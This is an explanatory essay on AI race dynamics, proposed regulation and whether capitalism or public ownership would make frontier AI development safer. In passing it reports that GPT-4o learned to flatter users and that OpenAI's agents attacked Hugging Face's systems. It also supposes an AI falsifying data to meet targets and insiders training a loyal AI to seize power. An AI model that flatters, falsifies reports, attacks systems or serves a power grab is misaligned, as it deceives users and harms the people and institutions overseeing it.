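With the weak rule, the developer earns $160 million by doing nothing, more than it could by doing its previous share. The stronger rule raises both companies' profits because each gains from the other's work as well as its own. This result depends on how the companies share revenue and who moves first. But weak rules don't always backfire. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety.

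The danger is greatest if legislators regulate the hospitals and banks that use AI but not the developers. Amodei's proposals avoid this because they apply to developers. They could still do harm if Congress passed a weaker version that overrode stronger state laws. Partly for this reason, Amodei opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the June framework.

### Rivals that the rule does not reach

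An American law would leave a Chinese developer free to continue at full speed. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares the American companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries could be in one too. If each expects the other to rush, a rule that binds only one may end that country's lead without removing the danger.

How long the lead would last depends on its size and on how much the rule slows the leaders. Suppose the companies under the rule are eight months ahead, each builds four much more capable models a year, and each model would speed up research by 20%. If they had to wait 90 days after each model, they would lose two months of progress a year, and a rival that kept moving at the leaders' old speed would catch up in four years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the rival would need only 16 months. But rivals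 that copy the leaders' published methods, or train on their models' answers, would also slow down when the leaders did.

Amodei proposes combining the rule with tighter controls on advanced chips and on China's remote use of data centres, which would slow Chinese developers and preserve more of the lead. He also wants coordination with China, and praised its September agreement with the United States on a hotline for reporting incidents. These aims conflict to some extent, since a country is less likely to trust a partner that is trying to keep it behind. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

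AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A country that already has inspectors and capability tests would be better able to offer others an agreement that everyone could check. Domestic rules would also reduce accidents at American companies, whatever China did, but they can't end a race between countries.

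Open-weight models are harder to control. A law can require a foreign company to pass tests before it sells a service in the United States, but people can download published weights from anywhere. The law could stop large American developers from publishing dangerous models. For foreign models, governments would have to rely on chip controls, agreements and better defences against misuse. A common rule would therefore give the most protection while only a few companies, using a great deal of computing power, had models with dangerous capabilities.

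### Legislation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American federal law requires a frontier developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model or to wait before using a new model in its research. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't limit how fast they can work.

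The AI measures closest to passing in Congress concern chips. The Business Times reports that lawmakers are negotiating over adding three export-control bills, which Amodei supports, to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. These bills might help preserve an American lead, but they would not make American companies use that lead to be more careful.

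Amodei's five principles are an outline, not yet a bill. The Democrats' sweeping victories in November's midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and unfinished bills expire when the current one ends. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

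## Whether the market economy itself is the obstacle

Liability, audits, charters and common rules all leave AI development in private hands. Some critics think none of them can last, because the companies will use their wealth to weaken whatever restrains them. If these critics are right, a law requiring a 90-day wait might pass after a frightening accident, and lobbyists might get the wait cut to two weeks a few years later.

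### Why restraint might wear away

Those who see the market economy itself as the obstacle argue that firms seeking profit have to grow, and that moving faster helps them grow. In their view, firms use the wealth they gain from AI to buy influence over the rules, and so gradually undo any rule that slows them down.

The claim that firms must keep growing comes from Karl Marx, whose theory of capitalism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as "relentless accumulation". It isn't true of all firms, since many family businesses stay the same size for decades. But it fits frontier developers such as Anthropic, which needs rapid growth or new capital to meet its computing commitments and earns most of its revenue from recent models.

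California offers some evidence that AI companies influence the rules. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, so the companies' opposition may not have been decisive. The industry's money also goes to both sides. OpenAI's president helped fund a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that favours safeguards.

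Rules do weaken over time, but governments sometimes strengthen them again. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the certification process in 2020. A society can survive this cycle when the accidents kill hundreds, but it may not get a chance to fix a rule whose failure leads to a catastrophe. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for the most extreme risks.

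### Long-term welfare and private ownership

*Capitalism and the very long term* (Venkatesh, 2025) makes a philosophical case against capitalism on the grounds that competing private owners will neglect people who are not yet born. The argument doesn't depend on capitalism being unjust. Venkatesh cites an estimate that 100 trillion people are still to come, about ten thousand times as many as are alive now.

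Future people can't buy anything today, so prices may not reflect what they need. One reply is that a chain of owners can represent them. Someone who plants oaks that will take 300 years to mature can sell the young forest to a buyer who expects to resell it, and the price at each sale depends on what people will eventually pay for the timber. Venkatesh answers that the chain may break if a government seizes the forest or people stop trading land. An owner therefore gives a distant benefit less weight than its probability warrants. The chain also can't help with human survival, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it.

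The same reasoning implies that investors discount the future too heavily. A catastrophe that ended society would also end its capital markets, but those markets could disappear while society survived. An investor is therefore always more likely than society to lose a distant benefit. American government debt, one of the safest investments, has paid about 1.7% a year above inflation over 30 years. At that rate, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth $19 today. At 0.1% a year, the allowance a well-known British review of climate change made for the chance of catastrophe, the same benefit is worth about $90.

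Venkatesh's weaker conclusion is that the economy should become less capitalistic, for example through taxes on harm, public research into catastrophic risks, or public control of dangerous industries such as AI. The stronger conclusion is that another system should replace capitalism as the main way of organising production.

The stronger conclusion needs two more premises. One is that capitalists will block the weaker reforms, because they can withhold investment, own newspapers and pay for political campaigns, while future people can't vote or strike. The other is that a different system would do better, partly because it would leave more room for altruism. A chief executive who holds back a dangerous product may lose investors and then the job, while a voter who supports a costly precaution takes no comparable risk. But Venkatesh is less confident in the stronger conclusion. He acknowledges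 that politicians answer to present voters, who may care little about the distant future.

An obvious objection is that capitalism produces growth, which makes later generations richer. Venkatesh doubts that capitalism deserves all the credit, and notes that growth can't compound forever. At 2% a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy.

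The weaker conclusion is much less radical than it sounds. In an online discussion of *Capitalism and the very long term*, one reader objected that most economists already want governments to tax or regulate harmful activities, and would call the result well-regulated capitalism. Amodei, who runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars, proposes a compulsory wait before a new model is used to help build its successors. Even that proposal would count as anticapitalism in Venkatesh's weaker sense.

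### An economy that does not aim at growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it doesn't. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They fear most that developers in a growth-oriented economy would in effect teach a superintelligent AI to pursue endless growth, and that the AI would treat people as resources for its own expansion.

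They offer no experiment to support this. Developers reward models for completing tasks and pleasing users, not for raising GDP, and a model wouldn't necessarily adopt the aims of the economy around it. There is evidence for a more modest version of the claim. OpenAI used customers' approval as a training signal for GPT-4o, and the model learned to flatter them.

O'Neill and colleagues propose that AI should satisfice, which means reaching several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. A satisficing AI that planned a city's transport might try to get everyone to work within 45 minutes on a fixed energy budget, instead of maximising the number of journeys. This could remove one reason for extreme behaviour. But the AI might still reach its thresholds in a way nobody wanted, for example by falsifying the travel data, so developers would still have to solve the technical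 problem.

Several of their other proposals could work within a market. Governments could cap data centres' energy use, or favour AI tools that answer questions over agents that act for their users. Businesses pay well for agents, so a company is unlikely to give them up voluntarily, but a law could restrict them. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest turning the main AI companies into non-profits under collective ownership, or moving AI development to a public institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

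### Which fears are about capitalism

In a 2021 interview, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He was thinking mainly of companies that use technology to cut jobs. He argued that people would worry much less about new technology, and could judge it on its merits, if every country had Scandinavian-style health care and child care, and perhaps a basic income.

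His example supports limiting markets more than replacing them, because Denmark is a market economy. One participant in the discussion of Venkatesh's article pointed out that Denmark ranks above Britain on an index of economic freedom. Another replied that Finland and Norway have far more state-owned business than the United States. Both can be right, since a country can combine open markets with high taxes and large public companies.

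Generous public services also wouldn't help people control a dangerous AI system. Chiang doubted this danger was real. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an article in which he questioned whether AI could design ever better versions of itself. Companies have since begun using AI to build its successors, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

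*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, builds on Chiang's remark. It classes a model's tendency to confuse facts or be tricked as a technological problem, and the questions of who gains from AI and who pays for its energy as problems of capitalism. For example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use the same technology to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues.

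The two kinds of problem overlap more for safety than for jobs. Changing who owns an AI company would not by itself produce the technical methods needed to keep a highly capable model under control, whatever the economic system. But the economic system affects how much developers spend on finding those methods and whether they wait until the methods work.

The essay's remedies would keep the market economy. Companies would pay for the environmental damage they cause, governments would tax their profits and enforce competition law, and directors would owe duties to people beyond the main shareholders. Schneier on Security opposes slowing AI down and wants to redirect it towards public benefit. Redirecting it makes sense for problems such as unfair energy bills. But if the race models are right about catastrophic risk, more competition could increase that risk even if companies shared the profits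 fairly.

### What happened in planned economies

The Soviet Union abolished most private ownership of industry and still had deadly accidents. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. The Soviet Union had been secretly developing these weapons after signing a treaty that banned them, though it had no commercial reason to do so.

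The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 had a design flaw. Inserting its control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected the flaw or made sure that Chernobyl's operators understood it.

Neither disaster involved competition for customers. The officials had orders to carry out and secrets to keep, and few outsiders could challenge them. The disasters show that removing the profit motive isn't enough to make an organization careful. They don't prove that planned economies are more dangerous, since the Bhopal gas leak happened at a private company's plant.

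Soviet consumer goods were often scarce and badly made. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a blog essay, describes an American visitor who could recognise foreign tourists' cars in 1989 because they still had windscreen wipers, while Soviet drivers had trouble replacing stolen ones. Planners could estimate how many cars people needed, but not how many wipers would break or be stolen. In a market, a shortage raises the price, and manufacturers make more without anyone calculating how many are needed.

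O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could overcome this difficulty by working out what people need and how to supply it with the fewest resources. AGI would help with the calculations, but planners also need honest information. Soviet factory managers, for example, understated what they could produce to get easier targets. A capable AI might catch some of this. But a society would need a safe AGI before it could trust one to plan the economy, so planning by AGI can't make the first AGI safe.

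Prices carry less information about safety than about a product like windscreen wipers. The same essay gives the example of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller that patients wanted, doctors prescribed and pharmacies sold, while hundreds of thousands of Americans died of opioid overdoses over two decades. The essay still favours markets over planning, but compares capitalism to a useful AI with a slightly wrong goal. Prices likewise show AI developers what clients want, but almost nothing about the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

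### One public laboratory without a competitor

A thought experiment can separate the effects of competition from those of private ownership. Suppose a government merges the two labs in the earlier game. As before, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if the merged lab is careful and 10% if it rushes, and a catastrophe costs outsiders $10,000 billion. With no rival to beat, even a private owner would be careful, because it would expect to earn $98 billion instead of $90 billion. But it would refuse the $2 billion precaution that lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, because nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders. A public lab that counted everyone's losses would take the precaution.

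| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two private labs race | 10% | $1,000 billion |
| One private lab has no rival | 2% | $200 billion |
| One public laboratory counts everyone's losses | 1% | $100 billion |
| Two private labs obey a law that requires care and the further precaution | 1% | $100 billion |

Ending the competition between the labs brings most of the improvement, and public ownership brings the rest. But a well-designed law achieves the same result with two private labs. The case for a public lab therefore depends on whether a government would run one better than it would write and enforce such a law.

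Competition from other countries would remain. Suppose two rival states each have a laboratory, with the same odds as labs A and B, and each government counts $5,000 billion of the losses as its own. Rushing for a $100 billion prize would be foolish, because it would raise a country's expected winnings by $26.2 billion and its expected losses by $200 billion. But a government that feared domination by its rival might value winning much more highly. It would rush if winning were worth more than about $763 billion to it, which is less than the United States spends on defence in a year.

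Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, leaves open whether merging Western developers would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling their chips might give the West a larger lead, part of which it could use for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own developers or by trying harder to steal the technology, and politicians who had created the project to beat China might refuse to let it pause. Teams inside the project could also compete with one another to finish first.

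A public laboratory would also have to judge its own work, or answer to another part of the same government. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split the agency partly because the two tasks conflicted. A separate regulator may not be enough. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that public bodies broke American clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private firms did, and were less likely to be punished.

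Outside criticism would also become harder. Hugging Face, an independent company, disclosed July's attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. With a single laboratory, fewer outsiders would have the expertise or motive to expose a problem. A government could classify the evidence, and a researcher who resigned in protest would have no other frontier developer to join. Forethought particularly fears that insiders could secretly train the only advanced AI to be loyal to them and use it to seize power. Its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but it is very unsure.

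### Public ownership beside private firms

Public ownership of AI became a political issue in 2026. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Italy's Five Star Movement called for state-run AI. The newspaper notes that the party confused state ownership with national control of data, which private Italian companies could also provide. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes political control and argues that every major communications technology has led to similar calls for it.

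Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that some AI companies would welcome nationalisation because it would free them from lawsuits, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. If he is right, taxpayers would take over the liability, and a company that expected this would have less reason to be careful. Nationalisation would also be expensive. Anthropic's value at its listing was about 5% of American GDP, although Karp expects a company's value to collapse once the government takes a large part of it.

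A smaller stake costs less but may not improve safety. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government shareholdings for their civic benefits, while Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for embracing them. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes two kinds of stake. Non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profits but no influence over the company. They would also give the government a financial reason to tolerate rushing, since half of lab A's shares would earn it an extra $13.1 billion if A rushed. A golden share would instead let the government veto certain decisions, such as a dangerous release. If the government held one in every American developer, it could impose something close to a common rule on all of them.

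Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company that Congress created in 1933 after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories there. The TVA brought cheap electricity to a poor region while private companies continued to supply most of the country. But in 2008 a dike failed at one of its coal plants and released about a billion gallons of wet ash, so public ownership didn't guarantee care either.

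Switzerland already has a public AI developer. Its universities and a national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an open model, using hydropower and data they considered legally usable. Apertus shows that a public body can make different design choices when it doesn't need to make a profit. But it is far less capable than the leading commercial models, so it puts little pressure on their developers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a cautious public entrant makes private rivals more careful, but a government would probably have to spend tens of billions of dollars to become a serious competitor.

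Several countries could share the cost of developing AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers the advantages and drawbacks of doing so. Forethought has also discussed a design based on Intelsat, the satellite network that governments founded in 1964, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment. A shared laboratory could reduce competition between its members and let staff from several countries monitor one another, but it would do little about a country that stayed out.

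### Whether to limit markets or replace them

The claim that companies will corrupt any regulator is also a problem for those who want to replace the market. A government too weak to maintain a 90-day wait would probably be too weak to take over the companies that oppose it. A critic could reply that nationalisation has to succeed only once, while regulation must survive every new Congress. But governments can also privatise what they own, as they did with Intelsat in 2001.

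Public officials would have their own interests too. Generals might want the laboratory to work faster, and a president might want it to announce a success before an election. Elections, courts and a free press would have to restrain these officials, but critics expect wealthy companies to defeat those same institutions. Government ownership would therefore make AI safer only if the public can control its government better than the government can control companies.

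The market economy itself may be the obstacle in some countries, and it could become one elsewhere if a few AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics. Even then, a new economic system would take years to build, while developers release new models every few months. People who want to replace capitalism therefore still have a reason to support tests, waiting periods and limits on political donations now.
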